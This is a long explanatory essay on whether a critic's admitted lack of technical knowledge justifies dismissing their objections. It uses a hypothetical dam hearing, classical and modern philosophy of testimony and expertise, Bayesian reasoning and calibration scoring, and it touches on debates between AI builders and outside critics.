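# Whether admitting ignorance disqualifies a critic of transformative technology

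## What is the argument that ignorance disqualifies a critic?

People who develop a powerful technology often answer its critics by pointing out what the critics do not know. They argue that someone who does not understand a technology cannot judge it, so nobody needs to take the objection seriously. This argument is common in disputes over engineering and science, and lately over artificial intelligence, where most of the people with something at stake have never built an AI system. Here, a *builder* is someone who develops a technology, or supplies parts for it, and speaks about it with that standing. An *outside critic* objects to the technology, or to claims about it, without having helped to build it. The *disqualification argument* is the claim that a critic who lacks technical knowledge, or admits to lacking it, should get no weight. If the critic admits ignorance, the builder does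 not have to prove it.

At a hypothetical public hearing on a proposed dam, a resident says that she knows nothing about hydraulics. But she has read the safety report, which assumes that the dam will never face a flood larger than any in 40 years of river records, and she asks why a larger one could not come. The dam's engineer replies that she has just admitted she does not understand dams.

That reply contains nothing about floods. Written out, it runs like this:

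1. The resident lacks a certain body of knowledge, K (here, hydraulics).
2. Only someone with K can judge the dam.
3. So the resident's objection deserves no weight.

Her own words establish line 1, and nobody at the hearing disputes it. Line 3 is the conclusion, so the argument depends on line 2, which the engineer has not supported.

Line 2 sounds right because "judge the dam" can mean two things. It can mean certifying that the dam will stand, which takes hydraulics and a good deal of geology and structural engineering, or it can mean noticing that a report leaves out large floods, which only takes reading the report carefully. Line 2 is plausible in the first sense, but the resident never offered to certify the dam, so the engineer needs it to be true in the second. Logicians call this equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* has a stock example that uses two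 senses of "end". It concludes that to die is to be happy, because life ends in death and happiness is the end that people live for.

Her point could matter a lot, and the arithmetic that shows this requires no knowledge of hydraulics. Suppose a flood big enough to overtop the dam has a 1 in 100 chance of arriving in any given year, independently of other years. The chance that 40 years of records contain no such flood is 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 67%. In that case, a designer who relied on the records alone would build for a smaller flood. Over the dam's first hundred years, the chance of at least one such flood is about 63%.

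The engineer may have a good answer. Maybe the spillway's designers used rainfall data for the whole region, or geologists looked for silt left by older floods. Either answer would draw on K and meet the objection. Jeremy Bentham, whose 1824 handbook of political fallacies the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, complained of debaters who use authority as a substitute for relevant arguments they could have given. The same problem arises at the hearing, where the engineer may well have the knowledge but has used it only as a credential.

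In 2006 the biologist PZ Myers named this kind of answer the "courtier's reply", after the story of the emperor with no clothes. He was responding to critics who told atheist writers that they did not know enough theology. A blog post, *The Courtier's Reply* (2011), grants that anyone can see the emperor is naked without knowing the colour of the imaginary clothes. But it argues that whether atheists may ignore theology depends on which parts of it bear on their reasons for rejecting belief. The same test applies to the dam. If hydraulics would change the point about 40 years of records, the engineer can explain how without discussing the resident.

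### Three conclusions in one

"Deserves no weight" is a vague phrase, and at least three claims can hide in it.

The argument may mean that the resident should not be allowed to speak at the hearing. That is a claim about how to run a hearing and has little to do with whether she is right. If 300 people want to speak in one evening, somebody has to choose among them. But people who live below a dam arguably have a right to speak about it, however little they know and even if they are wrong.

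Or it may mean that her word is not evidence. The engineer has a stronger case here. If she had said only "this dam is unsafe", listeners would have had to rely on her judgement of dams, which she had just told them not to do. But she pointed to a page of the report that anyone in the room can read. She offered an argument people can check rather than testimony, which is a claim they accept because of who makes it.

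On the boldest reading, the argument concludes that the resident's objection is false, which nothing about her could establish. That depends on whether the report allowed for larger floods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who rejects Thompson's proposal for a wetland because Thompson was once arrested for hunting without a licence, though the plan may still be excellent. Ignorance of hydraulics is more relevant to a dam than a hunting offence is to a wetland, and it might fairly lower a listener's expectations before she speaks, but once she has stated her objection, the listener can assess it directly.

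In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), John Locke listed several ways in which people win agreement in a debate, or at least "awe" their opponents into silence. One is the *argumentum ad verecundiam*, where a speaker invokes people so eminent that disagreeing with them looks insolent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests translating it as "appeal to modesty", because Locke's vocabulary of dignity and pride fits social rank better than expertise. On that reading, Locke objected to using shame to end a discussion, not to relying on people who know more. A critic who begins by apologising for what she does not know is easy to shame in this way.

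Another argument on Locke's list is the *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, in which a debater demands that the opponent either accept a proof or supply a better one. The engineer could also try this by asking what flood estimate she would use instead. She has none, but Locke would let her answer, "I may be ignorant, and not be able to produce a better", without conceding that the other side is right. Showing that the other side is right requires evidence about the subject itself.

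The same point applies to the engineer, whose bad reply does not make the dam unsafe. If the resident took the engineer's evasion as proof that the dam would fail, she too would be judging the dam by the person who spoke about it.

### Five things a critic may not know

The engineer also changed what the resident said. She admitted that she knew no hydraulics, and the engineer replied as if she had admitted that she didn't understand dams. "I don't know" always refers to something in particular, and in arguments over technology it tends to refer to one of five things.

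A critic of a proposed dam may not know how to build it or how it works, such as why the wall is thicker at the base. She may not know what it will do, such as whether farms downstream will lose the silt that fed their soil. She may not know how likely an outcome is. For example, she can picture the dam failing without knowing whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. She also may not know the published research and technical standards that engineers work from.

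A person can have any of these without the others. Someone who has operated a dam for thirty years may know how it behaves in every season but be unable to write a single equation. The engineer can explain the wall and build it, but may not know well how often the river produces a very large flood, because that depends on the climate and the records go back only 40 years.

So it matters what the critic admits not knowing. The resident's objection is no weaker if she cannot build a dam or say how likely a larger flood is, since her complaint is that the report's authors have not worked out that likelihood. Her ignorance of the literature could hurt her case more. There may be a standard method for estimating rare floods from short records, and the authors may have followed it in an appendix she took for boilerplate. Her objection would then fail because of something she did not know, and the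 engineer could show this quickly by giving the page number.

### Why builders find the argument reasonable

Builders who reason this way are usually not being cynical. They have limited time and hear many poor objections. In *The AI Builder's Guide to the Rest of the World*, Folkman describes a vice president who came to work after an evening with ChatGPT, sure that the team should make its model more creative by raising its "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Somebody on the team had to explain, diplomatically, why creativity can't simply be turned up with a setting. Folkman writes that meetings like this happen every day. That is one builder's impression, but few people who have worked in a technical job will find it hard to believe.

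A filter is tempting because it saves time. Suppose 300 written objections to the dam arrive and six of them are sound. Reading them all, at an hour each, would take the engineer seven and a half working weeks. Reading only the 30 from people with relevant training would take 30 hours, but if four of the sound objections are among those 30, the other two go unread. The filter is sensible if those two concern the car park and terrible if one concerns the flood that overtops the dam, but the engineer can't tell which is the case without reading them.

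Even where the filter makes sense, it only helps people decide what to read. It gives them no reason to reject an objection they have already read or heard. The engineer had already listened to the resident's whole objection, which took a few sentences, and giving it a real answer would have taken little more time than dismissing it.

An engineer who puts language models into working products makes a blunter case in *How Non‑Experts Took Over the AI Conversation (and Why It’s a Problem)*. The engineer had quarreled on LinkedIn with a marketer who claimed, among other things, that making models larger does not make them more reliable. The engineer first answered on the substance, citing research from the big AI laboratories, and there is nothing wrong with that. But the essay then goes much further, advising readers to listen to the people who ship the products and get called when they break,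 since nobody would ask a farmer to perform surgery. This comparison has the same flaw as line 2 of the dam argument, because a farmer who can't operate can still notice that the surgeon has marked the wrong leg.

Unlike the resident, the marketer and the vice president were also sure of themselves. Their confidence without knowledge was what annoyed the two builders, and a critic who opens by saying what she does not know does not share that fault.

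The stronger part of the builders' case concerns practical knowledge. Some knowledge is hard to put into words, and people learn it by working alongside someone who already has it. In *The TEA Set*, Harry Collins (1974) studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. The journals carried very good instructions, but Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that nobody got the laser to work without having spent time in a laboratory that already had a working one. Those who relied on the articles built something that looked like a laser but didn't work.

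This is evidence for the builders' side. It means that a critic can read everything in print and still miss something, and that an engineer may be right to distrust an objection without being able to say quite why. But if the engineer cannot explain the reason, people at the hearing cannot check it and have to take it on trust. The laser-builders' skill was also in getting a device to work, which is quite different from knowing how large a flood the river can produce.

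Rodney Brooks drew on this sort of experience in July 2017, after Elon Musk called AI the biggest risk that civilization faces and asked for regulation. MIT CSAIL's biography *Rodney Brooks* lists the founding of the robot maker iRobot and a decade as director of the university's computer science and AI laboratory. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* quotes Brooks telling an audience at MIT that people who issue such warnings "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". Those who do, he said, know "how hard it is to get anything to work at product level". Brooks had a point about outsiders who see a polished demonstration and assume that the product is nearly ready, but he was describing the difficulty of making a product in 2017, and Musk's warning was about what later machines would do.

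In that dispute, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. *Extinction risk from AI* is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. That phrase spread with a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in 2023, which put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Not all signatories read the statement the same way. Schneier signed it, then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he does not think AI threatens human extinction.

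Brooks's common thread no longer holds. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). The same month, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies much of the industry's chips, gave "a 0% chance" that the world would end by 2030 (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Both men are insiders, and the difference in their time frames plainly doesn't explain all of their disagreement.

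## Which criticisms need technical knowledge, and which do not?

Whether a layperson may judge a specialist's work is a very old question, and Plato wrote something for each side of it.

The best-known argument for deferring to people who know comes from Plato's *Crito*. Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito wants him to escape, partly because people will otherwise think Crito was too stingy to pay for it. Socrates asks why they should care what most people think. He points out that an athlete in training listens to his physician or trainer, ignores everybody else's praise and blame, and would ruin his body if he followed the crowd. Socrates argues that people should likewise heed "the one man who has understanding" about right and wrong.

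A builder could quote this against the resident at the dam hearing. But Socrates is rejecting the crowd's bare opinion, since Crito has only reported what people would think of him and given no reason to believe they would be right. Socrates also never sends for an expert on justice. He suggests that he and Crito "consider the matter together", and promises to change his mind if Crito can refute him. Crito has no claim to be a moral expert either. With no expert to consult, the two of them rely on arguments that either can check.

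In Book X of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that the person who uses a thing is the best judge of it. A cobbler makes the reins and a smith makes the bit, but the horseman knows what both should be like. A flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes play well, and the maker follows his instructions. Socrates says the player has knowledge, while the maker has only correct belief, which he gets from listening to the player. Someone who paints a picture of the reins has neither knowledge nor correct belief about them.

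Few people would go that far. Paul Shorey, who translated the passage, quotes in a note Coleridge's objection that a groom knows more about horses than his master does. The passage also helps only some outside critics. Plato was attacking poets, whom he compared to the painter because they describe cobbling and generalship without understanding them. A commentator who has never built a dam, lived below one or drawn water from one looks more like the painter than the horseman.

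In *Politics*, Aristotle argues both sides of whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and judge their conduct. Against it, he says that the best judge of a physician is someone who could have cured the patient, so physicians should answer to physicians, and geometers should choose geometers. Even in this argument, he accepts the judgement of people who have learned the principles of medicine but never practised. By that standard, someone who has studied hydraulics but never built a dam is qualified to judge one.

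He then answers his own argument. A crowd may judge better together than its members would alone, or at least no worse than the specialists. In some arts, the maker is also not the best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a steersman judges a tiller better than the carpenter, and a guest (in the usual translation) judges a feast better than the cook.

Samuel Johnson argued that people may criticize work they could not do themselves. James Boswell and two friends had written a pamphlet attacking *Elvira*, a tragedy by David Mallet. One of the friends, Dempster, felt guilty and said they had hardly any right to abuse the play, since they could not write one nearly as good. Locke had accused debaters of shaming their opponents into silence, and Dempster was doing the same to himself. Johnson disagreed. *Boswell's Life of Johnson, 1763* records him saying,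 "You may scold a carpenter who has made you a bad table," even if you can't make one yourself.

About six weeks earlier, when he first met Boswell, Johnson had been less generous. He complained that the actor David Garrick had refused him a free ticket for a friend, and Boswell said he could not believe Garrick would grudge such a trifle. Johnson answered that he had known Garrick longer, and "I know no right you have to talk to me on the subject." Boswell later wrote that he had perhaps deserved the rebuke. It is consistent with the remark about the carpenter, because anyone can see a bad table, but knowing a man less well is a real weakness when the speaker offers only an impression of his character.

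Users can judge a thing with authority, but only on what use has already revealed. The table, the house and the feast are also easy cases because people discover the faults by using the thing and seldom die of them. Someone who lives in a house knows that the roof leaks but may not know that the wiring behind the wall is about to catch fire. Farmers below a dam know whether water reaches their fields in July, but that experience doesn't tell them whether the dam would survive an unprecedented flood, and before the dam is built it has no users.

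### Questioning an expert without knowing the subject

Socrates had another way of judging specialists, which didn't require using what they made. In the 1914 translation of Plato's *Apology*, he tells the jury that a friend once asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the oracle said no. Socrates knew of no wisdom in himself, so he went looking for a wiser man to prove the oracle wrong.

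Socrates started with a politician who had a reputation for wisdom, and concluded that the man knew nothing worthwhile but thought he did. Next he asked poets what their own poems meant, and found that almost any bystander could explain them better. The craftsmen did know many things that Socrates did not, but each assumed that being good at his craft also made him very wise about other important matters.

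The jury heard only Socrates's version, and the politician might have described the conversation differently. Socrates's account also raises the question of how a man who claims no knowledge could test anyone. In *Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle treats examining people as a separate skill, aimed at "the ignorant pretender". Every subject has consequences that an outsider can grasp without learning the theory, but that anyone who has learned it must know, and an examiner asks about those. Aristotle writes that even amateurs do this, because everyone has the general principles it requires.

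The resident's questions could expose an engineer who is bluffing, but they can't show that the dam is safe. If the engineer says in the morning that the spillway can carry the largest recorded flood with room to spare, and in the afternoon that the same flood would reach the top of the wall, the resident can tell that something is wrong, even if she doesn't know which answer is the mistake. But if all the engineer's answers agree, she has learned much less, since a consistent account of a dam can still be false.

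### Checking an argument instead of trusting its author

Socrates and the resident both trusted reasons they could examine for themselves. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) used probability theory to explain why examining the reasons can make a speaker's credentials irrelevant.

He begins with two people who make surprising claims about rocks. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. If neither gives any reasons, a listener named Arthur sensibly gives Barry's claim a 90% chance of being true and Charles's 10%. Now suppose Arthur asks both for a full technical case, with references. The cases are equally good, he understands every step, and the references check out. Arthur should now consider Barry's claim at most slightly more likely to be true than Charles's.

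If Arthur knows a speaker's credentials, he still has good reason to ask for the argument, but once he fully understands the argument, the credentials tell him very little. Suppose David explains a claim in physics in detail, while Ernie's case for a different claim depends on several leaps of faith, and each says that nobody could make a better case for his claim. Learning that both men are physicists, or that both are clowns, would not make the two claims equally believable.

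Yudkowsky illustrates the reason with an imaginary sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time that it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 10% of 90%, or 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%. Learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, which in probability terms "screens off" the night.

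Expert opinion works in a similar way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who find those arguments come to believe the claim. Their belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist. A listener who already has the arguments no longer needs the sign. Writing P for probability and reading the vertical bar as "given", that comes to:

P(claim | argument, authority) = P(claim | argument)

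On those terms, the resident's admission makes no difference to an objection that her listeners can check completely. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that the equation holds only when listeners can check everything, and that few can. He says a leading expert is more likely to know of opposing evidence, which a listener cannot discover just by following the argument, and that some steps call for judgement that takes thirty years to acquire. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the authority E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself, though he reports finding a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

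The 300 written objections to the dam show how much imperfect checking matters. Four of the 30 from people with relevant training were sound, as were two of the other 270. The table gives the chance that an objection is sound when a listener has checked it and judged it sound, for checks of different reliability. Each check is assumed to be equally reliable for sound and unsound objections.

| | Critic has training | Critic has none |
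|---|---|---|
| Before reading the objection | 13% | 0.7% |
| After a check that is right 95% of the time | 75% | 12% |
| After a check that is right 99.9% of the time | 99% | 88% |

Even with the 95% check, a listener has good reason to consider who wrote an objection. Untrained critics make sound objections so rarely that most of their objections that pass the check are mistaken. This is a serious point in the builders' favour, and it explains why an experienced engineer can find an outsider's argument convincing and still suspect an error. With a much better check, the author's training would matter far less.

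How much a critic's technical knowledge matters depends on how hard the objection is to check. Anyone who can read can find out whether a dam report relies on 40 years of records. It is harder to check whether a crack will spread through the dam's foundation, so a listener may reasonably ask what expertise the critic has.

Robin Hanson, an economist, objected in the comments that full technical cases of the kind Yudkowsky describes are rare, and that the arguments people give are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people generally trust authority too much when they could at least partly assess the argument. He made an exception for climate change, where there are so many observations that an amateur who tries to check them all will do worse than one who tries to pick a trustworthy authority. A commenter in 2024 argued that the public now trusts experts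 too little. The commenter said that popular cranks explain themselves well, that their audiences overestimate how much they understand, and that a single unnoticed flaw can invalidate a whole argument.

That last worry is a good reason to be modest about one's own checking. It applies equally to the builder's arguments, which most of the public can't check either.

### What an admission of ignorance can defeat

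Sometimes listeners have to take a critic's word, and then an admission of ignorance does some damage. The philosopher John Pollock's work on *defeasible* reasoning helps to show how much. Such reasoning gives good grounds for a conclusion that later information may overturn. Pollock calls this information a defeater in *Defeasible Reasoning* and describes two kinds.

A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. Someone who has seen only white swans may conclude that all swans are white, then go to Australia and see a black one. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to stop trusting the evidence, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of something that looks red where all the light is red. It may be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

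Pollock illustrates undercutting with an example about testimony. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white. Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent and nobody should believe him. Simon has given his listeners a reason to disregard Herbert, but no reason to think that all swans are white, because Herbert might be incompetent and still be right by accident.

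A critic who admits ignorance undercuts her own testimony, as Simon undercut Herbert's. Suppose a listener thought before the hearing that there was a 1 in 50 chance the dam was unsafe, and raises this to 1 in 20 when the resident says it is unsafe. If she then adds that she knows nothing about dams, the listener should go back to about 1 in 50. The listener should not go down to 1 in 100, because her ignorance is no evidence that the dam is safe.

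An apparent exception is an inspector who has spent twenty years looking for cracks and says "I don't know of any". Her statement is decent evidence that there are none, but only because she has inspected the wall and would probably have found them. The same statement from the resident, who has never inspected it, is no evidence either way.

Pollock also holds that a conclusion stands if at least one undefeated argument supports it, and that an argument is undefeated only if every inference in it is. Suppose the resident doubts the dam because the wall looks thin to her and because the report uses only 40 years of records. Her admission of ignorance defeats the first argument, which depends on her ability to judge walls, but not the second. If she also claims, on her word alone, that the clay under the dam will slip when wet, her admission defeats that claim and any argument that relies on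 it.

The same rules sometimes favour the builder. In Pollock's example, Simon's remark about Herbert restores the conclusion that all swans are white, because the white swans still support it and Herbert's word was the only evidence against it. Similarly, if engineers have tested the concrete and found it strong, and the only objection is that it looks weak to the resident, their tests still support their conclusion after her admission of ignorance. If they had not tested it, discrediting her would leave everyone knowing as little about the concrete as before.

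### Unread books and platinum records

People often give too much weight to what a critic lacks. Dismissing a critic for not having studied enough is called the *courtier's reply*, and dismissing one for not having done anything comparable is called an *appeal to accomplishment*.

PZ Myers was responding to criticism of Richard Dawkins's book *The God Delusion*. Terry Eagleton, a literary critic, had asked in a review whether Dawkins had read Eriugena on subjectivity or Rahner on grace. Myers invented a courtier who is appalled that Dawkins has not studied Count Roderigo of Seville on the leather of the emperor's boots, but never explains how Roderigo shows that the emperor is dressed. Luke Muehlhauser, then an atheist blogger, similarly argued against Eagleton's list that it doesn't matter which theologian described God's grace best if there is no God.

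The philosopher Edward Feser thought Myers had simply given atheists a clever label for avoiding criticism, and called it the "Myers shuffle". He had a point, since some objections do fail because the critic hasn't read the answer. One traditional argument for God starts from the premise that everything that begins to exist has a cause. A critic who replies "then what caused God?" has missed the words "that begins to exist", since the argument's defenders hold that God never began. The argument may be bad for other reasons, but this objection doesn't address it, as the critic could have learned from half an hour's reading.

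Even so, telling a critic "you haven't read the theologians" gives a listener nothing to check. Saying "the premise applies only to things that begin" would answer the objection in a few seconds. Calling a response a courtier's reply can also be lazy, if the critic ignores an answer that someone has given.

A musician who promises to listen to critics once they have a platinum record of their own is making an appeal to accomplishment. Dempster applied the same argument to himself when he felt that he couldn't criticise a tragedy without being able to write one. Rodney Brooks came close to making it in 2017 when he dismissed Elon Musk and others because they did not work in AI.

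It is reasonable to ask what someone has accomplished when they offer advice on how to do a job, especially if the listener can't easily tell good advice from bad. The scientists Harry Collins studied were right to want help from people who had a working laser. A resident who has never poured concrete should not tell the crew how long to let it set. But asking why a report leaves out large floods is not advice on building, and experience building dams would not improve the question.

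### Six kinds of criticism

What a critic needs to know therefore depends on what she claims. The table sorts criticisms into six kinds and shows how the resident's admission that she knows nothing about hydraulics affects each one.

| Kind of criticism | Example at the dam | Knowledge it needs | What her admission takes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal contradiction | "Page 12 and page 80 give different capacities for the spillway." | Careful reading, and what the terms mean | Little, unless she has misread a technical term |
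| Missing evidence of safety | "The report considers no flood larger than those in the records." | What evidence the builders have given, and where else it might be | Little, if nobody can produce the evidence |
| Consent and values | "Nobody asked us whether we accept this risk." | Who bears the risk, who benefits and who had a say | Nothing, unless the objection assumes a particular level of risk |
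| Comparison with past cases | "The dam upriver failed, and its designers used short records too." | What happened there, and whether the two cases are alike | A good deal, if only an engineer can tell whether they are alike |
| Prediction of a specific failure | "The left end of the wall will give way in the first wet winter." | How that failure would happen, and the conditions at the site | Nearly everything, if the prediction rests on her word |
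| Claim that something is impossible | "Nobody could build a safe dam in this valley." | A law that rules it out, or a survey of every way to do it | Nearly everything, unless she can point to the law |

Pointing out contradictions seems to be the safest kind of criticism for an outsider, but technical terms can make consistent statements look contradictory. Engineers use "100-year flood" for a flood with a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any given year. Suppose a report records two such floods on a river in the last twelve years. A resident who takes the phrase literally will wrongly think that the report contradicts itself. If years are independent, the chance of two or more such floods in twelve years is about 0.6%, so it would happen on about one river in 160. That is still unlikely enough that she could fairly ask instead whether the report underestimates how often big floods come.

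When she says evidence is missing, much depends on her wording. After reading the report, she can vouch for "I have found no estimate of larger floods in this report." But "Nobody has estimated larger floods" is a claim about every study of the river, including those she has never heard of, and the engineer can disprove it by producing one study. Whether the builders owed the public such a study is a question about the burden of proof.

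A resident living below a dam can object that nobody asked for her consent without knowing any hydraulics. Her objection is about justice, and Socrates tells Crito that people should defer on justice to someone who understands it. But even if there are experts on justice, knowing hydraulics doesn't make an engineer one of them. The craftsmen in the *Apology* made much the same mistake when they assumed that skill in their craft made them wise about other important matters. The resident does need technical help if her objection depends on the size of the risk. If she says that no family should have to live with a 1 in 100 chance of drowning every year, her case is weaker if the true figure is 1 in a million, and she needs someone who knows hydraulics to tell her which it is.

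Comparisons are easier to make than to judge. The resident may be right that another dam failed and that its designers had short records. The engineer may answer that the other dam was made of earth, which water flowing over the top can wash away, while this one is concrete. The engineer has answered properly by explaining why a difference between the dams matters, but the answer is incomplete. The resident could point out, without knowing anything about concrete, that even if the dam survives, a great deal of water can still flow over the top and into the houses below.

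Predictions of a specific failure need the most knowledge about the dam, and builders often demand them. But a critic can have good grounds for expecting some failure without knowing which one. If a dam could fail in ten independent ways, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 in 100. Any specific prediction would very likely be wrong, even though the overall risk is about ten times the risk of any single failure. Somebody might also estimate the overall risk from how often similar dams have failed, without being able to explain any of those failures. So admitting that she can't say how the dam would break does little to weaken the resident's case, unless she has claimed that she can.

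Claims of impossibility vary more than the table can show in how much technical knowledge they need. If a promoter promised that the dam's turbines would pump all the water back uphill and still have electricity left over to sell, the resident could call this impossible knowing only the conservation of energy, which she may remember from school. The promoter's experience with turbines would not refute her. But if she said that nobody could build a safe dam in this valley, she would need to know of some law or fact that rules out every design. Otherwise she would mean only that she can't think of one that would work, which is a poor guide to what engineers can do if she admits she knows nothing about dams.

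The engineer can make the same kind of claim by saying "This dam cannot fail", which rules out every flood, earthquake and construction error, including those nobody has thought of. Justifying that claim takes far more knowledge than asking about the river records, and a career in dam-building may not provide enough.

In a real argument, people move from one kind of criticism to another without noticing. If the resident says the records are too short and so the dam will fail, the engineer can rightly reject the prediction, because short records don't show that a flood is coming, but would still have to explain why 40 years of records were enough.

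## How should listeners weigh a speaker who admits uncertainty, and how do they?

Some objections to the dam are too technical for most people at the hearing to check. If a geologist says that a crack will spread through the foundation and the engineer says it won't, the residents have to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can make that choice sensibly. His novice has no time to become an expert and doesn't trust her own opinions on the subject, so she can't judge the experts' answers directly.

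The philosopher Goldman describes a driver who is resting with his eyes closed while someone nearby reports the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has no reason to doubt the reports until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. A critic who admits ignorance is like a speaker who says she is blindfolded. Listeners have reason to doubt what she says about a car's colour, but if she says that the last lorry had a broken exhaust, she may well be right, because she could hear it.

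### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can use to choose between experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. He doesn't claim the list is complete. An admission of ignorance has a different effect on each.

Goldman thinks that when experts disagree, a novice can seldom check their arguments herself, because much of what they say is "esoteric", meaning that she can't tell whether it is true. But she can still watch how they respond to each other. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never answers any in return, Goldman considers this fair but not conclusive evidence that the first knows more. He is warier of speed and polish, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have both without knowing much.

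Admitting ignorance can hurt a critic when it leaves her unable to respond to an answer to her objection. Suppose a resident objects that the river records are too short, and the engineer says that rainfall data for the whole region make up for this. If she replies that she knows nothing about rainfall data, listeners who can't assess the data should move towards the engineer's view, at least until somebody challenges the point.

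Agreement among experts is harder to use than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if he is usually right. More generally, if X already believes a claim, Y's agreement adds nothing when:

P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) = P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

Y's agreement with X adds nothing if she is as likely to go along with X when X is wrong as when X is right, even if she does so only 40% of the time.

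Suppose the initial chance that the dam is unsafe is 1 in 50, and the geologist is eight times as likely to call a dam unsafe if it is unsafe than if it is safe. Her warning raises the chance to about 14%. If a second, equally reliable geologist drills separate holes and reaches the same conclusion, the chance rises to about 57%. But if the resident repeats what the first geologist said, it stays at 14%. So when the resident says "I don't know, I'm only going by what the geologist told us", she helps listeners who might otherwise count the same opinion twice. The engineer's side can have this problem too. If ten engineers all took their flood estimate from one study, they provide little more evidence about floods than one of them would, and it would help if they said so.

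Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, since a degree or a licence means that other experts thought its holder had mastered the field. The resident has no credentials in hydraulics, and anyone could have found that out, so her admission adds little. An admission would be more useful from someone with credentials. If the engineer says "I've designed nine dams, but I have never worked on a river like this one", listeners learn which of the engineer's statements that experience supports.

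Experts can also admit ignorance in a way that displays knowledge. Goldman distinguishes the main questions in a field from questions about the state of the evidence and what leading researchers make of it. A geologist who says "I don't know whether the crack will spread, and nobody else does either" has no answer to the main question, but she claims to know the field well enough to say that nobody has one.

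On interests, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Among studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Speakers usually lose some credibility when they admit ignorance, so the dam's critic has little reason to make it up. That is a good reason to believe her admission, but it doesn't make her impartial, since she may be worried about the price of her house, as the engineer may be about the contract.

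Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice can use them even if she can't judge an expert's answers when they are given, because some claims become easy to check later. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Hardly anyone can check this today, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to. People who keep getting such predictions right must know something that others don't.

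He admits that novices can seldom get these records, and that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness. He calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". A 2024 reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that philosophers should abandon the problem. But people at a hearing still face it, because they have to decide about the dam.

### Scoring how sure someone is

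A record of right and wrong answers doesn't show how sure the speaker was. *Calibration* is the match between how sure someone is and how often they are right. If a calibrated forecaster says "70%" a hundred times, she will be right about 70 times.

Forecasters often measure this with the *Brier score*. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference between the probabilities the forecaster gave and these outcomes. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

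Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions and gets 70% of them right. If she always says she is 95% sure, she misses by 0.05 when she is right and by 0.95 when she is wrong, so her score is:

0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725

If she had given the same answers but said "70%" every time, she would have scored:

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

On the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who knows nothing and answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25. An adviser who is right 70% of the time can do worse than that if she is overconfident. Her average score is 0.21 plus the square of the gap between 0.7 and the confidence she states, so it rises above 0.25 once she claims to be more than 90% sure.

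She could also do better than 0.21 if she knew which questions she was good at. Suppose she gets 90% right on half of them and guesses on the rest, so she is still right 70% of the time overall. If she says "90%" on the questions she understands and "50%" on the others, her score falls to 0.17.

| Adviser | Share right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 95% | 70% | 0.2725 |
| Always says 50% | Takes no side | 0.25 |
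| Always says 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Says 90% on half and 50% on the other half | 70% | 0.17 |

The adviser with the best score says "I don't know" half the time, which also makes her other answers more useful. When she says she is sure, a listener can expect her to be right nine times in ten. The adviser who is always sure is right only seven times in ten, and a listener can't tell which answers are the right ones.

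Admitting ignorance helps listeners only if the speaker does it about some things and not others. An adviser who says "50%" to everything is perfectly calibrated if half the answers turn out to be yes, but nobody learns anything from her. Similarly, if a critic says "I'm no expert, but" before every claim, whether or not she knows the subject, listeners might as well ignore it. The resident did better because she said that she knew no hydraulics but had read the report, and listeners could treat those two statements differently.

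A single admission at a hearing isn't a track record, though, and a bluffer can easily learn to make such an admission. A track record also needs to be fairly long to be reliable. Over ten questions, the adviser who is right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting nine or ten right, and then always saying "95%" would score better than always saying "70%". Over a hundred questions, the chance that the overconfident answers score better is well under 1%.

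Forecasts of disasters are especially hard to score. Suppose the engineer gives each of ten dams a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing over some period, while the resident says 1 in 20. If all ten are still standing at the end, the engineer gets a slightly better score. But even if the resident were right, there would be about a 60% chance of no failures. The result is therefore only weak evidence for the engineer's estimate, and waiting for clearer evidence could mean waiting until a dam fails.

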